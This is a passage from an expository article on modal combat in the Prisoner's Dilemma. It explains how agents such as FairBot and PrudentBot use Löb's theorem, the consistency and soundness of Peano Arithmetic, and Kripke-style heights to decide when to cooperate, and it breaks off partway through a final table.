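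The step from "DefectBot defects" to "there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates" requires assuming that PA is consistent, which is easy to miss because the step looks obvious. Barasz and colleagues call the distinction between the two statements essential when they first define DefectBot, since PA proves the first but only PA+1 proves the second. If q is "DefectBot cooperates", the step is ¬q → ¬□q, the contrapositive of □q → q. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □q → q only if it proves q. Since PA proves ¬q, it cannot prove the step unless it is inconsistent.

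Defection is hard to predict only because it is FairBot's default action. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so its cooperation is hard to predict instead. Against CooperateBot, CUPOD defects exactly if PA proves the falsehood that CooperateBot defects, that is, if PA is inconsistent (□⊥). So PA cannot prove that CUPOD cooperates with CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot always cooperates.

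PA+1 cannot predict the outcome of every such match either. The agent with the rule p ↔ □□q cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □□⊥ holds, so it defects only at heights 2 and above. As a comment under *is there only one fairbot* points out, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency to predict this defection, whereas PA+2 can predict it.

### The Payorian rule needs the assumption too

Payor's lemma gives a proof of cooperation without Löb's theorem, but predicting defection still requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* was published in March 2026, before its author had tried the match against DefectBot. After a commenter repeatedly raised the difficulty of proving that no proof exists, the author worked through the match and found that it needs the consistency assumption.

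The Payorian rule is p ↔ □(□p → q). Against DefectBot, q is false, so the rule becomes p ↔ □¬□p. The agent cooperates if PA proves that there is no proof of its cooperation. If PA proves that some statement is unprovable, it also proves its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. So the rule again reduces to p ↔ □⊥, as it must, because the Payorian rule and FairBot's rule define the same agent.

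The discovery also ruined a new agent that the author had proposed in the same comments. It was meant to cooperate only with opponents that respond to what it does, and so to exploit CooperateBot. It cooperates if PA proves two things together: that the opponent cooperates if the agent provably cooperates, and that the opponent defects if the agent provably defects. In symbols,

p ↔ □((□p → q) ∧ (□¬p → ¬q)).

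The agent and FairBot both defect and earn 1 each, even though FairBot looks like an ideal partner for the agent. Against FairBot, q is equivalent to □p, so the first condition is trivial. The second becomes □¬p → ¬□p, which means that PA does not prove both that the agent defects and that it cooperates. This is equivalent to the consistency of PA. The rule therefore reduces to p ↔ □¬□⊥, so the agent cooperates with FairBot only if PA proves its own consistency, which PA cannot do if it is consistent.

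Assuming that PA is consistent doesn't help the agent. Against DefectBot, only the person predicting the match needs that assumption. In this case, the proofs the agent searches for need it, but they are proofs in PA, which can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

### Acting on the first proof found

One might try to make FairBot's defection predictable by having it also search for a proof that its opponent defects. Contributors to LessWrong considered such a two-sided FairBot in 2012. It goes through all proofs in a fixed order until it finds one that its opponent cooperates or one that its opponent defects, then makes the same move. If it finds neither, it defects.

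PA can prove that the two-sided FairBot defects against DefectBot without assuming that PA is consistent. Some number k codes a proof that DefectBot defects, so FairBot's search ends at k or earlier. PA can check the numbers below k one at a time and confirm that none of them codes a proof that DefectBot cooperates.

Searching for proofs of defection as well as cooperation makes cooperation harder to prove. The argument that two ordinary FairBots cooperate starts from □A → B, meaning that if there is a proof that one of them cooperates, the other cooperates. This implication doesn't follow for the two-sided version, because an earlier proof that the first one defects might have stopped the search. We can dismiss that possibility if we believe that PA is consistent, but Löb's theorem applies only if PA proves the implication. If the agents search for proofs in PA+1 instead, ruling out contrary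 proofs requires the consistency of PA+1.

Whether the two-sided FairBot cooperates with its copy depends on the order of the proofs. If p is the statement that it cooperates, then p is equivalent to "some proof of p comes before every proof of ¬p". Two different sentences satisfy this equivalence. One is "0 = 0", which has a proof, and PA can prove that no earlier number codes a proof of its negation, so both sides are true. The other is "0 = 1", whose negation has a proof, and PA can prove that no earlier number codes a proof of "0 = 1", so both sides are false. The theorem that fixed points are unique does not apply, because □ expresses only that a proof exists, not where it comes in the list. Two programmers who number proofs differently could therefore write two-sided FairBots that behave differently, one cooperating with its copy and the other defecting. This would not be a contradiction,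 since the two results are about different programs.

The agent can avoid part of this problem by looking only for proofs that its opponent cooperates for a long but limited time, and then also looking for proofs that the opponent defects. The first search gives it time to find the proof that it cooperates with its copy, and because that search is finite, PA can still check all of it against DefectBot. But if the proof that some other opponent cooperates is too long to find in the first search, PA again can't rule out that the agent will first find a proof that the opponent defects.

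### Searching one theory after another

In the 2012 discussions, an agent called Masquerade needed a predictable FairBot as a component. Masquerade works out how its opponent plays against certain simple agents, its "masks", and chooses the mask that earns the most. If that mask earns more than mutual defection, Masquerade checks that the opponent will make the same move against Masquerade as against the mask. If so, Masquerade makes the mask's move. With DefectBot and FairBot as masks, it should choose the FairBot mask against FairBot and earn 2.

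The first version failed in this match. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that Masquerade cooperates, which requires proving that Masquerade will not choose the DefectBot mask. Masquerade would choose that mask if FairBot cooperated with DefectBot, since the mask would then earn 3. FairBot therefore needs a proof that it defects against DefectBot, and no such proof exists in PA.

The repaired version uses a FairBot that works up the tower of theories PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, stopping at some fixed theory. It first checks whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and cooperates if so. If not, it checks whether PA proves that the opponent defects, and defects if so. If neither proof exists, it repeats both checks with the next theory. Because the check for cooperation comes first, nothing can pre-empt a PA proof of cooperation, and two of these FairBots cooperate by the usual argument.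 Against DefectBot, the second check already succeeds in PA. Predicting the defection therefore requires only knowing that the first check fails, which PA+1 proves. An ordinary FairBot that searched directly in PA+3 would defect against DefectBot only if PA+3 is consistent, so PA+4 would be the first theory in the tower to prove that it defects.

The same problem arose in the match between Masquerade and the climbing FairBot. The proposed proof, in PA+3, relied on the claim that if PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates, FairBot cooperates. A reader asked how PA+3 could rule out an earlier proof in PA+2 that Masquerade defects. PA+3 does prove that PA+2 is consistent. But if PA+2 proved that Masquerade defects and PA+3 proved that it cooperates, PA+3 would be the inconsistent theory, and PA+3 cannot rule out its own inconsistency. Another participant then proposed a different argument for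 the same conclusion.

Heights show that the conclusion was right. "PA+i proves φ" is true at height n if φ is true at every height from i up to n−1. (If there are no such heights, it is true automatically.) If the agents climb at least as far as PA+4 and Masquerade looks for mutual cooperation before other outcomes, the moves are:

| | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
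| Climbing FairBot | C | C | D | C |
| Masquerade | C | D | C | C |

At height 0, every sentence is provable and both agents cooperate. FairBot also cooperates with DefectBot there, so at height 1 Masquerade finds a "proof" that the DefectBot mask will earn 3, and defects. At height 2, FairBot finds this defection in PA+1 and defects too, while Masquerade returns to the FairBot mask. Both cooperate from height 3 on, so PA+3 proves mutual cooperation but PA+2 does not. The error about DefectBot occurs only at height 0, but its effects last through height 2.

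### Agents that compare payoffs

Instead of asking what its opponent will do, an agent can ask which of its own actions leads to a better payoff. Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, wrote out the proofs for an agent of this kind, based on ideas of Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov. The agent receives a description of the game and of its own place in it, and follows the first of these rules that applies:

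1. If PA proves that the agent will cooperate, it defects.
2. If PA proves that the agent will defect, it cooperates.
3. If PA proves, for some numbers a and b with a greater than b, that cooperating leads to payoff a and defecting to payoff b, it cooperates.
4. Otherwise it defects.

The first two rules make the agent do whatever PA has proved it will not do, which Slepnev called "playing chicken with the universe". They are included because "leads to" in the third rule is only the "if … then" of ordinary logic, in which anything follows from a false condition. If PA proved that the agent will not cooperate, it would also prove that cooperating leads to any payoff, such as a million or minus a million. Nisan shows that if PA+1 is consistent, PA proves neither action impossible, so these two rules never apply.

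If PA is consistent, the payoff-comparing agent picks the better action in a simple one-player choice and cooperates with its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two FairBots cooperate without this assumption because the first thing each does is look for a proof of cooperation. The payoff-comparing agent checks two other rules first. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that the agent cooperates, so the first rule would apply and the agent would defect.

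Nisan also asked what happens if C and D are swapped in the payoffs, so that both players do well if both choose D. The earlier proof does not work with the letters exchanged, because the agent chooses C when it finds a certain proof and D when it doesn't. To show that the agent chooses D, one has to show that no such proof exists. A commenter suggested adding a rule that chooses D if D is provably better. Nisan replied that the rule for C would still come first, so one would still have to show that it does not apply.

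The proof that Nisan eventually posted uses the assumption of consistency to do this. PA proves that the two copies make the same choice, so C leads to 0 and D leads to 1 (every payoff in this game is one lower than in the table at the start). Suppose PA also proved that C leads to a and D leads to b, with a greater than b. If a were anything other than 0, PA would have proved that C leads to two different payoffs, and therefore that the agent does not choose C. Likewise, if b were anything other than 1, PA would have proved that the agent does not choose D. PA can prove neither of these if PA+1 is consistent. So a is 0 and b is 1, which contradicts the assumption that a is greater than b. The third rule therefore does not apply, and both copies choose D.

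### The report-writer and the manager

In the 2026 comments under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the post's author divides such agents into a "quant", which searches for proofs and reports how the opponent will respond to each available action, and a "manager", which acts on the first report it receives. A prudent manager would cooperate if that report predicts that the opponent will match the agent's action, and defect otherwise.

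Suppose the quant goes through the proofs in a random order, determined by a seed that nobody else knows. Anyone who knew the seed could run the agent and see what it does. Proving that the agent makes the same move for every seed requires showing that the quant cannot find a different report first. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every possible report, and the manager might then do anything.

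Whether PA's consistency guarantees a single report depends on what a report means. Suppose it uses the ordinary "if … then", and PA proves both "if I cooperate, you cooperate" and "if I cooperate, you defect". These statements don't contradict each other. Together they imply that the agent does not cooperate, which could well be true. The chicken rules in Nisan's agent exclude this case. The post favors treating the opponent as responding to a *proof* of the agent's action, because a proof is what the opponent looks for. The two statements then begin "if I provably cooperate", and together they imply that there is no proof that the agent cooperates. A consistent PA cannot prove that any statement is unprovable, so on this reading two conflicting reports can exist only if PA is inconsistent.

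Even if PA proves that the agent cooperates, an opponent that searches through proofs in some order might find a proof of the opposite first, unless PA is consistent. "Provably" in a report should therefore perhaps mean provable in PA+1, which is PA with the added assumption that PA is consistent.

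## What protects FairBot from being exploited

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves q, the statement that its opponent cooperates. FairBot is therefore safe from exploitation as long as □q → q is true for every opponent, meaning that the opponent cooperates whenever PA proves that it does.

If PA proves that an opponent cooperates with FairBot, then the opponent does cooperate. FairBot's safety depends on this implication being true, but not on anyone proving it, because FairBot never looks for such a proof. PA cannot prove the implication for DefectBot, for example. Barasz and colleagues call FairBot unexploitable assuming that PA is sound. Against many opponents, the weaker assumption that PA is consistent is enough.

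### Opponents that halt

Suppose the opponent halts and returns D when it receives FairBot's source code. Its run has finitely many steps, which can be checked one by one in PA, so PA proves that the opponent defects. If PA also proved that the opponent cooperates, PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, FairBot never cooperates with such an opponent. This argument covers DefectBot, CliqueBot and every program that limits the length of its searches.

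The argument only requires that PA can verify the opponent's defection, which is also possible for some opponents that run unlimited searches. CUPOD, for instance, defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so PA can check that proof whenever CUPOD defects. The risk comes from opponents that defect by default after an unlimited search fails. A consistent PA never proves that such a search fails, so it could, without contradicting itself, prove that a defecting opponent cooperates.

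### A FairBot with a consistent but unsound theory

An example worked out from the definitions shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an "unsound FairBot", which searches for proofs in PA+¬Con(PA), meets an agent Y that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent, so that q ↔ □⊥.

Since □⊥ is an axiom of the unsound FairBot's theory, q follows in one step, so the unsound FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. But PA is consistent, so Y defects and earns 3, while the unsound FairBot earns 0. Checking the heights gives the same result, because the unsound FairBot's rule is p ↔ □(□⊥ → q), and when q is equivalent to □⊥, the formula inside the box is true at every height.

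| | Height 0 | Height 1 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound FairBot | C | C |
| Y | C | D |

Other opponents can also exploit the unsound FairBot. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so PA+¬Con(PA) proves □φ for every sentence φ. The unsound FairBot therefore cooperates with any opponent whose rule is to cooperate if a certain PA proof exists, whatever the proof is of. One such opponent is TrollBot, which Barasz and colleagues define as cooperating with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. The unsound FairBot defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot finds no such proof and defects, while the unsound FairBot cooperates with it.

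The ordinary FairBot defects against Y because its rule becomes p ↔ □□⊥, and □□⊥ is false from height 2 on. But if PA were consistent and still proved □⊥, Y would exploit the ordinary FairBot too. Assuming that PA is consistent does not rule this out.

### How much soundness FairBot needs

Full soundness excludes it, but so do weaker assumptions. The LessWrong post *Yet more modal combat* proposes an agent that searches in two proof systems. The post assumes that neither system proves a false statement, though its author suspects that a weaker assumption would be enough. A commenter suggests Δ2-soundness for agents whose rules combine statements about provability using "and", "or" and "not".

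The term comes from the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies sentences by how they use "there is" and "for every":

- A Σ1 sentence has the form "there is a number x such that …", where a computer can check the rest for any given x. Examples are □φ and "this program halts".
- A Π1 sentence has the form "for every number x, …", again with a checkable condition. An example is ¬□φ.
- A Σ2 sentence has the form "there is an x such that for every y, …", and a Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that …".
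- A sentence is Δ2 if PA proves it equivalent to a Σ2 sentence and also to a Π2 sentence. Any combination of Σ1 sentences using "and", "or" and "not" is Δ2.

A theory is Δ2-sound if every Δ2 sentence it proves is true, and soundness for other classes of sentences is defined the same way. If PA is Δ2-sound, FairBot is safe against all the agents the commenter has in mind.

Δ2-soundness is no stronger than Σ1-soundness, which implies that every program PA proves to halt does halt. Suppose PA proves a false Π2 sentence, "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)". Then some number n has no such y, but PA also proves "there is a y such that R(n, y)", which is a false Σ1 sentence. A Σ1-sound PA therefore proves no false Π2 sentence, and so no false Δ2 sentence. *Hierarchical incompleteness results for arithmetically definable extensions of fragments of arithmetic* (2018) gives a more general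 result, that a Σn-sound theory remains consistent when all true Σn+1 sentences are added. For n = 0, this means that a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence, so consistency is enough against CUPOD, whose cooperation is a Π1 statement.

No modal agent can exploit FairBot if every theory in the tower PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on is consistent. If a modal opponent defects, some PA+k proves that it defects. If PA also proved that it cooperates, PA+k would be inconsistent. The condition is also necessary. If PA is inconsistent, DefectBot exploits FairBot. If PA is consistent and PA+n is the first inconsistent theory in the tower, then PA proves the false sentence □ⁿ⊥, and the agent that cooperates if and only if □ⁿ⊥ is true exploits FairBot.

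FairBot needs PA to be fully sound only if the opponent can be any formula of arithmetic. If PA proved even one false sentence φ, the agent that cooperates if and only if φ is true would exploit FairBot.

### Which other rules are unexploitable

If PA itself were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone, including DefectBot, just as CooperateBot does. Other unexploitable agents behave differently in this case.

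An August 2026 comment under *is there only one fairbot* lists four unexploitable rules of rank 0 without nested boxes, and only FairBot's leads to cooperation with a copy. The commenter worked this out with the help of Claude, an AI model, and did not give a full proof, but a check using heights confirms it.

A rule of this kind can only combine □q, □¬q and □⊥. At height 0 all three are true. At greater heights □⊥ is false, and □q and □¬q cannot both be true, because q is either true or false at height 0. A rule is therefore defined by whether it outputs C or D in each of four cases: at height 0, and at greater heights when □q is true, □¬q is true, or neither is. This gives 16 possible rules.

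An unexploitable agent has to defect when PA proves that its opponent defects, since otherwise DefectBot would exploit it. It also has to defect when PA proves neither cooperation nor defection, since otherwise Y would exploit it. (Y cooperates at height 0 and defects from height 1 on, so from height 2 on both □q and □¬q are false.) The two remaining cases are free, which leaves exactly the four rules in the comment:

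| Rule | Move at height 0 | Move at greater heights if □q is true | Result against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ (DefectBot) | D | D | Both defect |
| □⊥ (Y) | C | D | Both defect |
| □q ∧ ¬□⊥ | D | C | Both defect |
| □q (FairBot) | C | C | Both cooperate |

If PA is sound, all four are unexploitable, because they cooperate only when PA proves that the opponent does, if at all.

The agent with the rule p ↔ □□q is also unexploitable if PA is sound. If it cooperates, PA proves □q, so □q is true. That means PA proves q, so q is true as well. The comment gives two further examples: rules with three or more boxes in front of q, and the FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1.

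The □□q agent needs a stronger assumption than FairBot to be safe, even against DefectBot:

| Against DefectBot | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | D | D |
| □□q agent | C | C | D |

At height 1, PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. DefectBot exploits the □□q agent there but not FairBot, so PA's consistency is not enough to protect the □□q agent, even against an opponent that halts.

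A reply in *is there only one fairbot* concludes that the □□q agent is unexploitable but not provably so, because PA+1 cannot prove that the agent defects against DefectBot. However, PA+1 cannot prove that FairBot is unexploitable either, and neither can any other PA+n. FairBot's safety against the agent that cooperates if and only if □ⁿ⊥ is true is equivalent to □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥, which is false at height n, so PA+n cannot prove it. FairBot is still safe against every modal agent if PA is sound.

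### Reasons to trust PA

The usual reason for trusting PA is that its axioms are true of the natural numbers. Logical deduction from true axioms yields only truths, so everything PA proves is true. Since a contradiction cannot be true, PA cannot prove one. This argument shows that PA is sound as well as consistent, and its soundness protects FairBot against every opponent. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, notes that the argument can be carried out in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, or in much weaker systems. By the usual standards of mathematics, this proves that PA is consistent.

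Some mathematicians have remained unconvinced that PA is consistent. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, said in a 2010 lecture that he seriously suspected that someone might one day find an inconsistency in PA. The usual argument for consistency assumes that the natural numbers definitely have or lack every property that PA can express. Voevodsky pointed out that some of these properties are uncomputable, so if someone derived both a sentence and its negation, we might have no way to find out which is true by checking the numbers. About a year later, Edward Nelson announced a proof that PA, and even a small part of a much weaker theory, is inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error, and Nelson withdrew the claim.

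A proof that PA is consistent need not be circular, even though Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that neither PA nor any weaker theory can prove PA's consistency. Chow points out that the proof need not use a theory stronger than PA. It can use one that is weaker in most respects but has an additional principle that PA cannot prove. Gerhard Gentzen found such a proof in the 1930s, using primitive recursive arithmetic, a modest theory of finite calculations, together with one principle about the ordinals below the ordinal ε₀.

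Chow describes these ordinals as nested lists, without mentioning infinite sets. A list is either empty, written [], or a finite sequence of lists. To compare two lists, one goes through them entry by entry, as with words in a dictionary. A list is an ordinal if all its entries are ordinals and no entry is larger than the one before it. The smallest ordinals, [], [[]], [[], []] and so on, correspond to 0, 1, 2 and so on. The ordinal [[[]]] is larger than all of these.

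Gentzen's principle is that no sequence of these ordinals can keep decreasing forever. For example, a decreasing sequence that starts at [[[]]] must next go to a list of finitely many empty lists. If that list has a million entries, at most a million further steps are possible. Decreasing sequences that start at larger ordinals also end, but this is harder to prove.

*Goodstein revisited* (2014) explains that Gentzen defined a procedure that simplifies PA proofs step by step, and showed that PA is consistent if the procedure always ends. Each step lowers an ordinal that Gentzen assigned to the proof, so the procedure always ends if these ordinals have no infinite decreasing sequence. This principle is needed only for sequences that a simple kind of program, called primitive recursive, can generate. It is also known to imply that PA is Σ1-sound, so someone who accepts it can trust FairBot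 against modal agents too.

David Hilbert hoped to prove the consistency of mathematics by strictly finite reasoning. *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (Zach 2026) describes Hilbert's method, which applies to formal proofs containing terms such as "a number with property A". One replaces the term with 0. If this makes an axiom false, the failure provides a number with property A, and one substitutes the smallest such number instead. With a single term, one correction is enough. But a proof can contain many such terms nested inside one another. Showing that the corrections always end then requires induction on ordinals, and Zach concludes that the infinite may return "through a back door".

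*The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) argues that a sceptic who rejects the argument from the natural numbers must accept either Gentzen's induction or the higher-order constructions that Gödel used in another consistency proof, or else doubt that PA is consistent. It also argues that one cannot half-accept an intuition, so a sceptic who considers one unreliable should discard it completely.

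Andersen (2024), in *Logical Akrasia*, argues that even people who use PA without such doubts face a dilemma. Using PA means relying on its consistency, because an inconsistent theory cannot help them tell truths from falsehoods, but PA does not prove its own consistency. They can either be agnostic about its consistency, which Andersen calls "extremely odd at best", or be committed to something their own theory does not prove. Andersen calls the second option arithmetical akrasia, after the Greek word for acting against one's own judgment. Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom does not remove the problem, because they then rely on the consistency of the resulting theory, PA+1, and so on for each further theory.

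Andersen suggests two ways out. One is to deny that the consistency of PA is a logical principle in the relevant sense. The other is to give up the ideal that a theory should prove everything its user is committed to, which Gödel's theorem makes unattainable. One could instead require that the user's wider practice of forming beliefs justifies the commitment. The second option suits someone who submits FairBot to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. They can believe that PA is sound because its axioms are true of the natural numbers, even though PA cannot prove it. If they were agnostic about PA's consistency, they would also have to be agnostic about whether FairBot defects against DefectBot.

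## PrudentBot tests its opponent from a stronger system

FairBot is hard to exploit, but it misses an easy gain against CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. FairBot finds a proof in PA that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates too, and both players earn 2. FairBot could have earned 3 by defecting, since CooperateBot would have cooperated anyway.

Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault. They argue that picturing the agents as people is what makes it seem a merit of FairBot to cooperate even with those that trust it blindly. Many things could act as CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma, and most of us would "defect" against them without a qualm. Their example, which they admit is facetious, is the common cold. Someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might start an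 outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. If we treat not mutating as the virus's "choice", the virus is a CooperateBot, and "cooperating" with it would mean going out and infecting one's friends in return.

They allow two exceptions. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, one might negotiate with it. And if one cared about viruses as much as about one's friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second exception answers much of the opposing intuition. If taking advantage of a trusting opponent is bad in itself, the payoffs should include that, and a large enough penalty would make cooperating the better move. With the payoffs as given, defecting earns 1 more because CooperateBot cooperates regardless. In the 1987 passage where he suggested exchanging Gödel numbers, Binmore also held that rational players should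 be able to exploit bad play.

### The definition and four matches

To exploit CooperateBot without losing FairBot's cooperation, an agent has to tell the two apart. One difference is how they treat DefectBot: CooperateBot cooperates with it and FairBot doesn't. Barasz and colleagues therefore define PrudentBot as the agent that cooperates with X if and only if

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
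- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

Let p be "PrudentBot cooperates with X", q "X cooperates with PrudentBot" and r "X cooperates with DefectBot". Since PA+1 proves whatever PA can derive from ¬□⊥, the rule is

p ↔ □q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬r).

The first half is the cooperation test and the second half is the DefectBot test. At a given height, the cooperation test succeeds if q is true at every lower height. The DefectBot test succeeds if r is false at every lower height other than 0. Height 0 doesn't matter for this test because the hypothesis ¬□⊥ is false there.

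Against DefectBot, r is false, so the DefectBot test succeeds. But q is also false, so the cooperation test succeeds only if PA is inconsistent. PrudentBot's rule therefore reduces to p ↔ □⊥, as FairBot's does, and PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects.

CooperateBot passes PrudentBot's cooperation test. For the DefectBot test, PrudentBot searches for a proof in PA+1 that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 has such a proof only if it is inconsistent, and PrudentBot's rule reduces to p ↔ □□⊥. Since PA+1 is consistent, PrudentBot defects and earns 3. Predicting this defection requires proving that the search in PA+1 fails, which takes PA+2.

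Against FairBot, r is equivalent to □⊥, because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA is inconsistent. The DefectBot test becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥). The formula inside the outer box is a tautology, so the test succeeds, and PA proves that it does. PrudentBot's equation therefore reduces to p ↔ □q, and FairBot's is q ↔ □p. These are the equations for two FairBots, so PA proves, by Löb's theorem, that both cooperate.

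When PrudentBot plays its copy, r is again equivalent to □⊥, because PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □⊥ holds. The DefectBot test succeeds for the same reason as before, and the two copies cooperate.

| Opponent | PrudentBot at height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and above | PrudentBot earns | Weakest theory in the tower that proves PrudentBot's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | C | D | D | 1 | PA+1 |
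| CooperateBot | C | C | D | 3 | PA+2 |
| FairBot | C | C | C | 2 | PA |
| PrudentBot | C | C | C | 2 | PA |

PrudentBot is also unexploitable if PA is sound, because it never cooperates without a PA proof that its opponent cooperates.

The next table compares the four agents by what the row player earns in each match.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
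| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In every column, PrudentBot earns at least as much as any of the other three.

The table also suggests that tolerating CooperateBots can do indirect harm if many programs play one another and the more successful ones spread. Among FairBots, CooperateBots earn 2 in every match, as FairBots do, so nothing keeps the number of CooperateBots down. Once they make up more than half of the population, a new DefectBot averages more than 2 and starts to spread. PrudentBots offer some protection because CooperateBots earn 0 against them. But FairBots earn as much as PrudentBots in a mixture of the two and could gradually replace them by chance.

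### Why the DefectBot test cannot use PA

It would be simpler to run both tests in PA. The rule would then be

p ↔ □q ∧ □¬r.

This one-system variant still defects against DefectBot and CooperateBot, but it can no longer cooperate with FairBot. FairBot's move against DefectBot is □⊥, so the DefectBot test now requires a PA proof of ¬□⊥, which says that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA has such a proof only if it is inconsistent. An inconsistent PA would also prove q, so the whole rule reduces to

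p ↔ □⊥.

The variant defects. FairBot then finds no proof that the variant cooperates, so it defects too, and each earns 1. Two copies of the variant also defect against each other, because the variant's move against DefectBot is □⊥ as well. Barasz and colleagues give this loss of self-cooperation as the reason for using a stronger system in the DefectBot test.

We can use heights to show that the variant fails with every modal agent. All boxed sentences are true at height 0, and a modal agent's move depends only on boxed sentences, so it makes the same move against everyone at that height. The variant cooperates at a later height only if its opponent cooperated with it and defected against DefectBot at height 0, which no modal agent does. PrudentBot avoids the problem because its DefectBot test skips height 0.

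The variant can still cooperate with some programs that are not modal agents. For example, a program could compare its input with the variant's source code and return C if they match and D otherwise. PA can prove that this program cooperates with the variant and defects against DefectBot, so both tests succeed.

PrudentBot therefore needs the consistency assumption ¬□⊥ as an axiom in one of its searches to cooperate even with its own copy, whereas two FairBots cooperate without it. Someone predicting the match between two PrudentBots doesn't need the axiom, because PA alone proves that they cooperate. PA only has to verify that ¬□⊥ follows from ¬□⊥.

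Not every extra axiom would work. If the DefectBot test used PA+¬Con(PA), whose extra axiom □⊥ is false, the test against FairBot would be □(□⊥ → ¬□⊥). The formula in the outer box is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so FairBot would again pass only if PA proved its own consistency.

If PA were consistent but PA+1 were not, the DefectBot test would succeed against every opponent, and PrudentBot would act exactly like FairBot. It would miss chances to exploit some opponents. For example, it would cooperate with CooperateBot and earn 2 instead of 3. But no opponent that halts could exploit PrudentBot, because only the DefectBot test uses the stronger axiom, and PrudentBot would still cooperate only if PA proved that its opponent does.

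### Looking only at one's own match is not enough

PrudentBot has rank 1 because it checks how its opponent treats a third party. Barasz and colleagues find it a bit clunky that the definition of modal agents mentions other agents. They ask whether an agent of rank 0 could do as well as PrudentBot, and the answer is, surprisingly, no. Their Theorem 4.10 states that if PA proves that a modal agent X of rank 0 cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

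To prove this, let φ be X's formula, so that X cooperates with an opponent Z if and only if φ holds of the sentence "Z cooperates with X".

1. CooperateBot always cooperates, so PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot if and only if φ(⊤), where ⊤ is a sentence that is always true.
2. FairBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. By assumption, PA does prove this.
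3. PA can verify that proof, so it proves that FairBot cooperates with X. "FairBot cooperates with X" is therefore provably equivalent to ⊤.
4. Replacing one by the other in φ, PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot if and only if φ(⊤).
5. PA proves the left side of this equivalence by assumption, so it proves φ(⊤), and by step 1 it proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

The theorem covers every case in which X and FairBot both cooperate, because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that X does. If X considers only its own match, it cannot distinguish a FairBot that provably cooperates with it from a CooperateBot, because the two differ only in how they act toward other agents.

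A tempting rule of rank 0 illustrates the difficulty. Suppose an agent cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent will make the same move as the agent:

p ↔ □(p ↔ q).

This rule also cooperates with CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot's move does not depend on anyone else's. Against CooperateBot, q is true, so p ↔ q is equivalent to p. The rule becomes p ↔ □p, and by Löb's theorem the agent cooperates. The formula p ↔ q requires only that the two moves match, not that CooperateBot would have defected if the agent had.

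The tempting rule is another definition of FairBot. Substituting □q for p in the rule gives □q ↔ □(□q ↔ q), which PA proves using Löb's theorem. Since fixed points are unique, p is equivalent to □q.

An agent that meets FairBot has to deal with FairBot's actual rule, and PrudentBot does this, getting 2 from FairBot and still getting 3 from CooperateBot. One could still blame FairBot for the result in Theorem 4.10, because it defects against an agent over a move that would be reasonable in a situation that does not arise. If FairBot's proof system were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone, and the best reply would be to defect, as against CooperateBot. An agent that reasons this way will defect against an inconsistent FairBot and cooperate with a consistent one. But FairBot cannot prove in PA that PA is consistent, so it cannot prove that the agent will cooperate, and it defects.

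### PrudentBots that use different systems

Two FairBots can cooperate even when they search in different extensions of PA, but two PrudentBots cannot always do so. Let Prudent(a, b) be the agent that runs its cooperation test in PA+a and its DefectBot test in PA+b, so that the ordinary PrudentBot is Prudent(0, 1). Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author of the 2014 paper, gave the condition for two such agents to cooperate. Each agent must run its DefectBot test in a system that proves the consistency of the system the other uses for its cooperation test. For Prudent(a, b) and Prudent(c, d), this means b > c and d > a.

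The condition follows from how the agents treat DefectBot. Prudent(c, d) cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA+c proves the falsehood that DefectBot cooperates, which happens only if PA+c is inconsistent. It therefore cooperates with DefectBot at heights 0 to c and defects from height c+1 on. The other agent's DefectBot test in PA+b covers only heights b and above, so it succeeds exactly when b is greater than c.

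If both DefectBot tests succeed, each agent's move depends only on whether it can prove that the other cooperates. Both systems contain PA, so the argument for FairBots with different theories applies, and both agents cooperate. If one agent's DefectBot test fails, that agent defects from some height on. The other agent's cooperation test then fails, so both end up defecting.

| | Prudent(0, 1) | Prudent(0, 100) | Prudent(99, 1000) |
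|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent(0, 1) | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| Prudent(0, 100) | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
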